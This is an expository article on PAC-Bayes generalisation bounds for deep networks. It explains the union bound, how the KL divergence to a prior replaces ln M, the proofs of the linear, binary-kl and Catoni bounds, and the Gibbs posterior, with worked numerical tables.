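# How KL divergence to a prior bounds the population error of deep networks

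## Training error, population error and the problem of counting parameters

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an upper limit on a predictor's error on new data, computed from its error on the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds are generalisation bounds for learners that output a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. They add to the training error a term that measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of that distribution from another one, fixed before anyone looked at the data. Interest in these bounds for deep learning grew because older bounds, which depend on the size of the network, exceed an error rate of 100 per cent for networks of ordinary size.

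### Risk, gap and confidence

An example is an input together with its correct label, such as a photograph and the word "frog". A predictor h maps inputs to labels, and a loss function scores each prediction against the correct label. The most common loss in classification is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, but most of the theory applies to any loss between 0 and 1.

The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss of h on the n training examples. The population risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is R(h) − R̂(h).

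We can't compute R(h) because we don't know the distribution. R̂(h) is informative about R(h) only because the theory assumes that training and future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, but say it is not at issue in the puzzle over deep networks.

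Even when examples are drawn independently, a training set can be unrepresentative of the population by chance. A bound is therefore stated with a parameter δ, often 0.05, and the probability of drawing a training set for which the bound fails is at most δ.

### One predictor, then many

Suppose someone writes down a predictor before seeing any data. Its losses on the n examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of such numbers, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

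R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Alquier (2021) derives this bound in a few lines in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(tn(R − R̂)) over training sets is at most exp(nt²/8) for every t > 0. Markov's inequality then implies that the probability that R − R̂ exceeds s is at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). This expression is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for s gives s = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.05, s is 0.0052, about half a percentage point.

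A trained network does not qualify, because it was chosen using the training data. With 20 examples labelled by coin flips and a million predictors that guess at random, each predictor has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of labelling all 20 correctly, so on average about one does. If a learner selects that predictor, the training error is zero but the population error is one half.

The usual solution is to estimate population error on a test set. Training doesn't use these examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the network's error on them. However, this leaves less data for training. Practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35 per cent of their data for testing, according to Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*. A test set can also certify that a network has low population error, but it doesn't explain why.

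To use all the data for training, one needs an inequality that holds for every predictor the learner might have chosen. For a class of M predictors, listed in advance, the union bound supplies it. The probability that at least one of M inequalities fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so it is enough to allow each a failure probability of δ/M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class then satisfies

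R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

and the learner may pick among them by any method at all. Alquier describes ln M as the price of learning which of the M predictors is best. For n = 55,000 and δ = 0.05 the price runs as follows.

| Class size M | ln M | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.012 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 0.046 |
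| 2⁴⁷¹'⁰⁰⁰ | 326,000 | 1.72 |

The added term grows slowly with M because it depends on ln M. A class of 10¹⁰⁰ predictors adds less than five percentage points. The last row is a network of 471,000 weights, small by current standards, in which each weight can take only two values. The added term passes 1 once ln M reaches roughly 2n, here 110,000 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or about 159,000 bits for the entire network.

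An upper bound of 1.72 on an error rate is useless, since an error rate can't exceed 1, and is usually called vacuous. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the term for bounds greater than the largest possible loss. It makes sense to extend it to any bound no better than what we know without training, such as the error rate of guessing, which is 0.5 with two balanced classes and 0.9 with ten.

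### Why counting parameters fails

Weights are in principle real numbers, so a network architecture contains infinitely many predictors and ln M is infinite. The classical solution is to replace ln M with a measure of how many labellings the class of predictors can produce. A class of two-label classifiers shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of those points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

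A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights in L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. This dimension grows with both the parameter count and the depth.

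Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, worked out what this means for small networks that sort MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into 0–4 and 5–9. They had 55,000 training images. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and the best known upper bounds on the VC dimension ran from 26 million to 187 million. Upper bounds can be far too high, but the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, and a bound for the whole class drops below 1 only with about that many examples. Dziugaite and Roy point out that 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to exceed the number of training images, since each unit takes 784 pixels as input, which makes 56,448 weights.

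Stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps) can train networks to fit random labels, so we can't ignore the architecture's full capacity by assuming that SGD reaches only a subset of the class with limited capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks with the settings they had used for the true labels. An Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100 per cent training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was between 86 and 89 per cent with true labels, depending on the regularisation, and 9.8 per cent with random ones, which is about chance. On ImageNet, with about a million images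 and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels without tuning for the task. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the fraction grew.

The experiment rules out any useful bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and n. Such a bound must hold for randomly labelled data, where the gap is about 0.9, so its value is at least about 0.9. Its value is the same for the true labels, so there too it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Penalties on large weights do not solve this problem, since the Inception network kept a test accuracy of 85.75 per cent with weight decay and data augmentation both switched off. The experiment is not evidence that networks generalise badly, and *From Approximation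 to Emergence* (2026) places the weakness in bounds that depend only on the architecture.

Later work has measured this capacity to memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that GPT-style models trained on uniformly random data store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that a family of small transformers stored about 0.78 bits per parameter on random labels. The labels of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits. If Zhang's Inception network could also store at least 0.78 bits per parameter, which is a guess, it would have room for nearly eight times that many bits.

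Parameter count is a poor measure of capacity because it can understate or overstate it. The family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, an old example that Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat. The count can overstate the capacity of a large network because many settings of the weights compute the same function. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives this as a reason why the dimension of the parameter space can mislead.

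Researchers disagree about whether the random-label result called for a new theory. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no one had yet found a formal measure under which such large models count as simple. Wilson (2025) replies in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such measures had existed for decades, and that the behaviour is not peculiar to networks. For example, a polynomial of order 150, fitted with a penalty that rises with the order of each coefficient, can pass through pure noise, yet it fits a simple curve to data with simple structure. In Wilson's view, the mistake was to measure every predictor's complexity by the size of the class it belongs to.

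### Unequal weights

The union bound never required equal shares. Give each predictor h in a countable class a weight P(h), fixed before seeing the data, with the weights summing to 1, and allow h a failure probability of δP(h). The failure probabilities still sum to δ, and the result is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With equal weights of 1/M, ln(1/weight) is ln M for every predictor, or 13.8 nats when M is one million. Suppose we instead put half the weight on one predictor and spread the other half evenly over the rest. Then ln(1/weight) falls to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the favoured predictor and rises to 14.5 for each of the others. With 55,000 examples, the term added to the training error falls from 0.0124 to 0.0058 for the favoured predictor and rises to 0.0126 for the others. A good guess about which predictor training will select therefore tightens the bound a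 lot, while a bad guess loosens it only slightly, so a very large class is not an obstacle in itself.

The function P is the prior. In *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, van Erven (2014) writes that it need not be related to anyone's beliefs, and Wilson adds that it need not include the true hypothesis or be used in training. If the prior is badly chosen, the inequality still holds but is loose.

The inequality also does not require the large weights to go to simple predictors. The proof would be the same if they went to the most convoluted predictors in the class. The weighted bound is therefore consistent with the argument by Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with good generalisation. If simple predictors do deserve larger weights, that is because of the kind of data people collect.

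### Randomised predictors and the KL divergence

This scheme fails with continuous weights, because a smooth prior gives any single setting of the weights probability zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite. We can instead bound the risk of a randomised predictor, which is a distribution Q over predictors. For each new input, we draw a fresh h from Q and use its answer. The population risk R(Q) and empirical risk R̂(Q) are the averages of R(h) and R̂(h) under Q. A bound on R(Q) therefore applies to the average over networks drawn from Q, and the network at the centre of Q could do better or worse.

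The price of Q relative to P is the KL divergence, the average under Q of the log density ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = E_{h∼Q} [ ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) ]

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q equals P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q puts probability where P has none. Swapping Q and P generally changes its value. If the prior P gives each of two predictors probability 1/2, the divergence is about 0.37 nats for a Q that splits 90 to 10, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for a Q that always uses the same predictor.

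The second of those figures is the same ln M term that appears in the union bound. If Q puts all its mass on one predictor h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), which equals ln M when the prior gives all M predictors equal weight. The divergence is smaller if Q spreads its mass over several predictors. Suppose 1,000 predictors out of a million fit the data equally well and Q chooses among them uniformly at random. Under a uniform prior, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1,000,000/1,000), or 6.9 nats, half its value when Q picks a single predictor. The same holds for continuous weights. If Q is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability p, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p). PAC-Bayes inequalities replace the ln M in the union bound with KL(Q‖P), up to small corrections.

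Q is called the posterior, which can mislead people who know the term from Bayesian statistics. Q can be any distribution chosen after seeing the data, whereas a Bayesian posterior is determined by the prior and the likelihood through Bayes' rule. To get Q, for example, Dziugaite and Roy trained a network by SGD, placed a Gaussian around the resulting weights and adjusted it numerically. They centred their prior on the network's random initial weights.

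Gaussians are the usual choice because their KL divergence has a closed form. For means μ_Q and μ_P and covariance matrices Σ_Q and Σ_P in d dimensions it is

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ tr(Σ_P⁻¹Σ_Q) − d + (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀ Σ_P⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ_P) + ln( det Σ_P / det Σ_Q ) ]

If every weight has standard deviation s under Q and σ under P, independently of the others, this reduces to

KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) [ s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ]

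The first term measures how far the mean has moved from the prior's, and the second measures how much the standard deviation has changed. For a single weight, moving the mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence. Narrowing the standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds ½(0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or 1.81 nats.

If Q narrows all 471,000 weights to a tenth of the prior's spread, the KL divergence is about 850,000 nats, nearly eight times the 110,000 at which the bound for 55,000 examples becomes vacuous. Halving the spread of every weight gives 150,000 nats, and narrowing it by 10 per cent gives only 4,900. If Q narrows just 1,000 weights to a tenth of the prior's spread and leaves the remaining 470,000 exactly as they were in the prior, the divergence is 1,800 nats. The parameter count is the same in every case, but the divergence depends on how precisely the data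 have to fix the weights.

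## How a KL penalty turns training error into a bound on population error

The PAC-Bayes proof gets an inequality containing KL(Q‖P) by comparing averages over predictors. The union bound can't produce one, because it adds up failure probabilities one predictor at a time. The PAC-Bayes proof has four steps, and the bounds in common use differ mainly in a choice made in the first step. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) gives a proof close to the one below and identifies which steps need assumptions about the data.

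### The proof in four steps

We begin by choosing a function F(h, S) that is large when the predictor h does much worse on new data than on the training set S. The simplest choice is β(R(h) − R̂(h)), for some positive number β.

Next we change the measure. We want to limit the average of F under Q, but Q depends on the data in ways we can't control, whereas P does not depend on them at all. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality relates the two. For every Q,

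E_{h∼Q}[F] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_{h∼P}[e^F]

The proof takes two lines. Let G be the distribution whose density relative to P is e^F / E_P[e^F]. Substituting this density into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[F] + ln E_P[e^F]

The left side is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality. Shifting Q towards predictors with a large gap can raise the average of F under Q, but that average can exceed the KL divergence by at most a term that is the same for every Q.

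That term is the exponential moment E_P[e^F], and the third step is to bound it. It varies with the training set, so we average it over training sets to get E_S E_P[e^F]. Since P does not depend on the data, we can swap the two averages and write E_P E_S[e^F]. The inner average now involves a single predictor chosen independently of the data, so Hoeffding's lemma and similar results apply. This swap is the only place where the proof uses the prior's independence from the data. Let ξ be any upper bound on E_P E_S[e^F].

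Finally, Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, then, E_P[e^F] is at most ξ/δ, and for all Q

E_{h∼Q}[F] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ)

The bound holds for all Q at once because it can fail only when E_P[e^F] > ξ/δ, and that event does not involve Q. On any other training set, the change of measure gives the bound for every posterior. A learner can therefore try a thousand posteriors and keep the one with the smallest bound, without correcting for the number tried. The union bound had to divide δ among the candidates.

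Rivasplata and colleagues point out that the three usual assumptions (a prior independent of the data, a bounded loss and independent examples) serve only to bound the exponential moment. Anyone who can bound it another way can drop these assumptions.

### The linear bound

With F = β(R(h) − R̂(h)), Hoeffding's lemma gives ξ = exp(β²/8n). Dividing the inequality by β, we get

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/β + β/(8n)

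Alquier credits this bound to a preprint by the statistician Olivier Catoni. Increasing β shrinks the KL term but raises the last term. Their sum is smallest at β = √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))), where it adds √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) to the training error. The result is the weighted union bound with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln(1/P(h)).

However, the proof requires β to be chosen before seeing the data, and the best β depends on the KL, which depends on the data. The usual remedy is to list K candidate values in advance and give each a failure probability of δ/K, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(K/δ). Alquier recommends a geometric grid. With n = 55,000 examples, there are 11 powers of e between 1 and n, so K = 11 and the grid adds ln 11, or 2.4 nats. If the best β lies within the grid, some grid value is within a factor of √e of it, and using that value raises the added term by at most 13 per cent.

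The linear bound has the advantage that, for a fixed β, we know exactly which posterior minimises it: the Gibbs posterior.

### The binary-kl and square-root bounds

Hoeffding's lemma treats every predictor as if its losses varied as much as losses between 0 and 1 can. A sharper F measures the gap with the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the training error q as its probability of heads and one with the population error p:

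kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Take F = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). For the 0–1 loss, the number of training errors nR̂(h) has a binomial distribution, so we can write out the average of e^F as a sum over the possible counts k. The unknown R(h) cancels from every term, which leaves

ξ = Σ_{k=0}^{n} C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^{n−k}

Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n comes up heads exactly k times in n throws, and for large n the sum is about √(πn/2). Maurer (2013) proved in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which first appeared in 2004, that the sum lies between √n and 2√n for n ≥ 8. The upper limit also holds for losses strictly between 0 and 1, because e^F is convex in the losses and so its average is largest when every loss is 0 or 1.

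We also need a statement about the average risks R̂(Q) and R(Q), not the average of F. Since kl is convex in its two arguments together, Jensen's inequality implies that kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the average of kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) under Q. The result is

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved this bound in 2001 with a larger logarithmic term, and Maurer reduced it to its present size. The numerical bound on population error is the largest p for which kl(R̂(Q)‖p) does not exceed the right side of the inequality. No general formula gives this p, but we can find it by bisection because kl(R̂(Q)‖p) increases as p moves above the training error.

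Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², loosens this into a bound one can read off directly:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Setting F = 2n(R(h) − R̂(h))² in the four steps gives the same bound directly, because the exponential moment of this F is also at most 2√n by Pinsker's inequality. David McAllester proved the first bound of this type in the late 1990s, with larger corrections. The version that Alquier quotes has 2.5 ln n + 8 in place of ln(2√n), which is 35 nats instead of 6 for 55,000 examples.

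### Why low training error helps so much

The difference between the last two bounds is largest when the training error is near zero. If R̂(Q) = 0, then kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p). With B = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, the kl bound becomes R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^{−B} ≤ B, so it behaves like KL/n. The square-root bound adds √(B/2) to the training error, whatever that error is. If the KL stays the same, halving the kl bound takes about twice as many examples, while halving the square-root term takes about four times as many.

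Training error fluctuates less when errors are rare. For a predictor with population error p, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5/√n when p = 1/2 but only about 0.1/√n when p = 0.01. When the training error q is close to p, kl(q‖p) is approximately (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), so the same gap between q and p gives a larger kl when the fluctuation is smaller. Pinsker's inequality replaces the denominator with its largest value, 1/2, which it reaches only at p = 1/2, and therefore gives a looser bound when errors are rare.

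For training errors in between, we can use a refined version of Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q below p. Solving it for p gives the explicit form that Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(2R̂(Q)·B) + 2B

At zero training error this bound is 2B, which has the right rate but is about twice what exact inversion gives when B is small.

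### One example in all three forms

Suppose the predictors with zero training error have a total prior probability of m, and let Q be the prior restricted to them. Then R̂(Q) = 0 and KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/m). The bounds on the population risk become

- linear: (ln(1/m) + ln(1/δ))/β + β/(8n)
- square-root: √( (ln(1/m) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )
- binary-kl: 1 − (mδ/2√n)^{1/n}

For n = 55,000 and δ = 0.05, they take the following values. The linear column uses β = 10,000 throughout, as if it had been fixed in advance.

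| Prior mass m | KL (nats) | Linear, β = 10,000 | Square-root | Binary-kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 23 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.0006 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.0043 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2,303 | 0.253 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 23,026 | 2.33 | 0.458 | 0.342 |

In the second row, β = 10,000 is almost the best value, so the linear bound matches the square-root bound. In the other rows, this β is too large or too small. The binary-kl bound is less than a tenth of the square-root bound in the second row, but only a quarter smaller in the last. It also gives a useful guarantee when the prior mass is very small. If one predictor in 10¹⁰⁰ fits the training data, a predictor chosen at random from those that fit has an error rate below half a per cent.

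The binary-kl bound's advantage over the square-root bound shrinks as training error rises. With a KL of 2,303 nats, the square-root bound adds 0.145 to any training error. The binary-kl bound adds 0.041 to a training error of zero and 0.108 to one of 0.1. At a training error of 0.4, where the population error could be near one half, it adds 0.145, the same as the square-root bound.

With two balanced classes, the binary-kl bound at zero training error stays below the 0.5 error of random guessing as long as the KL is less than about n ln 2, or one bit per training example. If the labels are coin flips, each predictor fits all n of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so m averages exactly 2⁻ⁿ over random labellings. The KL is then typically at least about one bit per example, and the bound is about one half or more, as it must be. With true labels, m can be far larger for the same network and prior.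 The bound can therefore differ between true and random labels, the two cases that Zhang and colleagues used against bounds that depend only on the architecture. For a real network, however, nobody can compute m by listing the zero-error predictors and adding up their prior mass.

The bound can fail if the prior depends on the data. Take the earlier example of 20 coin-flip labels and a million guessing predictors, one of which gets all 20 right. With a uniform prior, the KL for selecting that predictor is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and the binary-kl bound is 0.61, which is above the predictor's true error of 0.5. If someone instead looks at the labels first and puts the whole prior on that predictor, the KL is zero and the formula gives 0.23, which is below the true error. The swap of averages fails here because the prior picks a different predictor for each set of labels, so there is no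 fixed predictor to average over fresh data.

### A bound for a single draw

These bounds concern the average risk of networks drawn from Q, but people usually want a guarantee for the one network they have. A variant of the proof provides it if that network is a random draw from Q. Dividing by the density ratio turns an average under Q into an average under P, so

E_S E_{h∼Q}[ exp( F(h, S) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ) ] ≤ ξ

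We then apply Markov's inequality to the training set and the draw together. With probability at least 1 − δ over both,

F(h, S) ≤ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(ξ/δ)

Setting F = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) gives the binary-kl bound for the network h itself, with the log density ratio at h in place of its average. The proof doesn't require Jensen's inequality or a convex F. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) traces one such bound to a 2007 monograph by Catoni.

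In the worked example, the density ratio is 1/m for every predictor that Q can select, so the figures in the table apply unchanged to a single draw. In general, the ratio varies from draw to draw. If P and Q are Gaussians with equal covariance, the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed with mean KL and variance 2·KL. For a KL of 2,303 nats, the standard deviation is 68 nats, about 3 per cent of the mean, so in high dimensions the single-draw bound is only slightly looser than the averaged one.

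The guarantee is also weaker in that it covers one rule for turning data into a posterior, instead of all posteriors at once, because Markov's inequality now involves a draw from a particular Q. Someone who tries ten rules and keeps the best result has to divide δ by ten. The bound also doesn't cover the network at the centre of Q, which is usually the one that training produced. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) extends the bound to this network by adding the difference between the network's gap and the average gap under Q, and that difference needs its own bound.

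### How tight the theorem can be

The proof leaves the choice of F open. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied every bound that the proof yields when F is n times a convex function of the training and population error. They showed that a better choice of F can improve the bound only slightly.

Their result involves a sharper relative of the linear bound, also from Catoni's monograph. For a chosen b > 0, it takes F = n[−ln(1 − R(h)(1 − e^{−b})) − bR̂(h)]. For the 0–1 loss the average of e^F over training sets is exactly 1, so no √n appears, and the bound is

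R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −bR̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^{−b})

Foong and colleagues proved that, for any given training error and KL, no convex function gives a smaller bound than Catoni's with the best b. They used an earlier result to show that this minimum equals the binary-kl bound without the term ln(2√n). The best b depends on the data, so we can't use the minimum directly as a bound, but no convex function chosen in advance can give a smaller value on average over training sets.

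Catoni's bound with a fixed b is not always the best choice in practice either. Foong and colleagues simulated a case with 30 examples in which two outcomes were equally likely, a training error of 30 per cent with a KL of 1 nat and a training error of 40 per cent with a KL of 50 nats. On average, the ordinary binary-kl bound was tighter than Catoni's with any single b, since it has no parameter that could be set wrongly for one of the two outcomes.

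For large datasets, the distance from the floor hardly matters. With 55,000 examples, ln(2√n) is 6.15 nats and adds about 0.0001 to a bound at zero training error. With 30 examples, it is 2.4 nats and adds as much as 0.08. If a PAC-Bayes bound already uses the binary-kl form and is still very loose for a network trained on tens of thousands of images, a better F will not fix it, and the KL has to be reduced.

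Langford asked in 2002 whether the term can be removed altogether. Maurer showed that √n is the right order for the exponential moment, so removing the term would take a completely different proof, and he considered Markov's inequality the loosest step. The union bound for a single predictor has no such term. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu still treated the question as open in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025). They replaced the KL with other divergences and matched the union bound, but only for finite classes with a uniform prior.

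### Comparison with a test set

If Q = P, the data have not influenced the predictor and the KL is zero. All n examples then act as a test set, so we can compare the PAC-Bayes bound with test-set bounds. The Chernoff bound is kl(R̂‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, which is the binary-kl bound without the ln(2√n) term. The binomial tail bound is tighter. It is the largest population error for which the probability of seeing so few test errors is at least δ. With one error on 18 test examples and δ = 0.1, the binomial tail bound is 0.20, the Chernoff bound is 0.24 and the binary-kl PAC-Bayes bound is 0.35. The floor of Foong and colleagues equals the Chernoff bound when Q = P, so no choice of convex function makes the PAC-Bayes bound as tight as the binomial tail bound.

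A test set has a different drawback, since the learner can't train on it. To see which drawback is greater, Foong and colleagues compared the tightest bounds they could get from each method on small classification tasks. Each task had a one-dimensional input, two classes and only 30 examples. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to produce the classifier, prior and posterior that made a given bound as small as possible. In one variant, the networks were trained to produce the convex function too. They then averaged each bound over 1,024 new tasks.

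When the learner used 40 per cent of the examples to build the prior, the PAC-Bayes bounds with a trained parameter or function were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail bound, with 40 per cent for training and 60 per cent for testing, was the tightest. Catoni's bound and the bound with the trained convex function were almost equal to the floor, so the choice of function does not explain why the PAC-Bayes bounds were looser than the binomial tail bound. However, the classifiers with the best test-set bound had roughly twice the actual error of the PAC-Bayes classifiers at the same split, because they had learned from 12 examples instead of 30.

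Holding out a test set is therefore the better choice for someone who wants the smallest certified bound on population error, even with 30 examples. PAC-Bayes has a stronger case when the data are too scarce to set any aside, or when the aim is to find out which property of the learned distribution explains its low error. These problems were also small and artificial, and nobody can optimise priors and posteriors as thoroughly for large networks.

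### Losses with no maximum

Language models and many classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This loss has no upper limit, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. The change of measure and Markov's inequality still work, but Hoeffding's lemma requires a bounded loss, so we need another way to bound the exponential moment.

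The standard approach is to assume one. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, review the versions in use. Suppose we know a function ψ such that, for every predictor h and every λ in some range, ln E[exp(λ(R(h) − ℓ))] ≤ ψ(λ), where ℓ is the loss of h on one random example. The linear bound becomes

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + ψ(λ)/λ

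For losses between 0 and 1, we can take ψ(λ) = λ²/8, and setting β = λn gives the earlier linear bound. If the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then ψ(λ) = λ²σ²/2.

The assumption has to hold for the worst predictor in the class, which can be far worse than the one we care about. Casado and colleagues trained Inception networks on CIFAR10 and estimated the variance of the cross-entropy across examples. It was 3.6 after ordinary training, 2.2 with a penalty on large weights and 12.6 after training on random labels. A single ψ for the whole class has to allow for the network trained on random labels.

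They therefore derived a bound in which each predictor has its own ψ and only the average under Q counts, so a posterior that puts more weight on predictors with steadier losses gets a tighter guarantee. The bound also holds for all λ at once, which removes the need for a grid but adds ln n to the numerator. But the ψ functions depend on the unknown distribution of the data, so computing the bound requires an assumption about them, for instance that the loss changes slowly as the weights change. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails, and the training data may not reveal it, because a rare example with an enormous loss can greatly raise the population risk without appearing in the training set.

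## The Gibbs posterior and what its inverse temperature does

The linear bound holds for every posterior at once, so a learner can pick the posterior that makes it smallest. With β, n and δ fixed, only two terms depend on Q, and the learner has to minimise

R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β

This problem ranges over all probability distributions on the predictors, yet its solution is a short formula.

### The posterior that minimises the linear bound

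The Gibbs posterior G_β multiplies the prior probability of each predictor by exp(−βR̂(h)) and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

G_β(h) = P(h) exp(−βR̂(h)) / Z, where Z = E_{h∼P}[ exp(−βR̂(h)) ]

The normalising constant Z is the partition function. G_β is the distribution G from the change of measure in the previous section, with F = −βR̂(h), so the identity used there becomes

KL(Q‖G_β) = KL(Q‖P) + βR̂(Q) + ln Z

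and, after dividing by β and rearranging,

R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β = −(1/β) ln Z + KL(Q‖G_β)/β

The first term on the right does not involve Q, and the second is zero only when Q = G_β. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the unique minimiser, and the linear bound for it reads

R(G_β) ≤ −(1/β) ln Z + ln(1/δ)/β + β/(8n)

The names come from statistical mechanics. Training error corresponds to energy, 1/β to temperature, and −(1/β) ln Z to free energy.

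The identity also shows that using another posterior Q raises the objective above its minimum by exactly KL(Q‖G_β)/β. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, 2015) uses this to study learners restricted to a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians. The best member of the family is the one with the smallest KL(Q‖G_β).

The minimisers of the binary-kl and square-root bounds are also Gibbs posteriors, for some β that depends on the data, or the limit of these posteriors as β grows. This is because the two bounds depend only on the mean training error and the KL to the prior, and they increase with both. If Q has the same mean training error as G_β, the identity reduces to KL(Q‖P) = KL(G_β‖P) + KL(Q‖G_β), so G_β has the smallest KL to the prior of any posterior with that training error.

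Z depends on the prior only through the distribution of training errors that the prior produces. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a similar statement for a large class of PAC-Bayes bounds, where the best guarantee a given prior allows depends only on this distribution. The whole distribution matters, not just its average, as their small example with n = 500, β = 100 and δ = 0.05 shows. A prior split evenly between a predictor with no training errors and one that is wrong half the time has an average training error of 0.25. Its free energy is 0.007, and the linear bound is 0.062. A prior that puts all its weight on one predictor with a training error of 0.1 has a better average but a worse bound, 0.155, because the posterior must also put all its weight on that predictor.

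### β as an exchange rate

In the expression R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β, each nat of divergence adds as much as a 1/β increase in training error. At β = 2,000, lowering the training error by one percentage point reduces the total if it adds fewer than 20 nats of divergence.

As β approaches 0, the penalty on KL divergence outweighs the training error and the posterior approaches the prior. As β goes to infinity, the penalty becomes negligible and the posterior concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training error. If those predictors have prior probability m > 0, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to them, and the KL approaches ln(1/m). As Catoni (2007) points out in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, m is always positive with the 0–1 loss because the training error can take only finitely many values. With a continuous loss, m can be zero, and the KL then grows without bound.

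Between these extremes, the mean training error never rises. Differentiating −ln Z with respect to β gives

d(−ln Z)/dβ = R̂(G_β)

and differentiating again gives

dR̂(G_β)/dβ = −Var_{h∼G_β}[R̂(h)]

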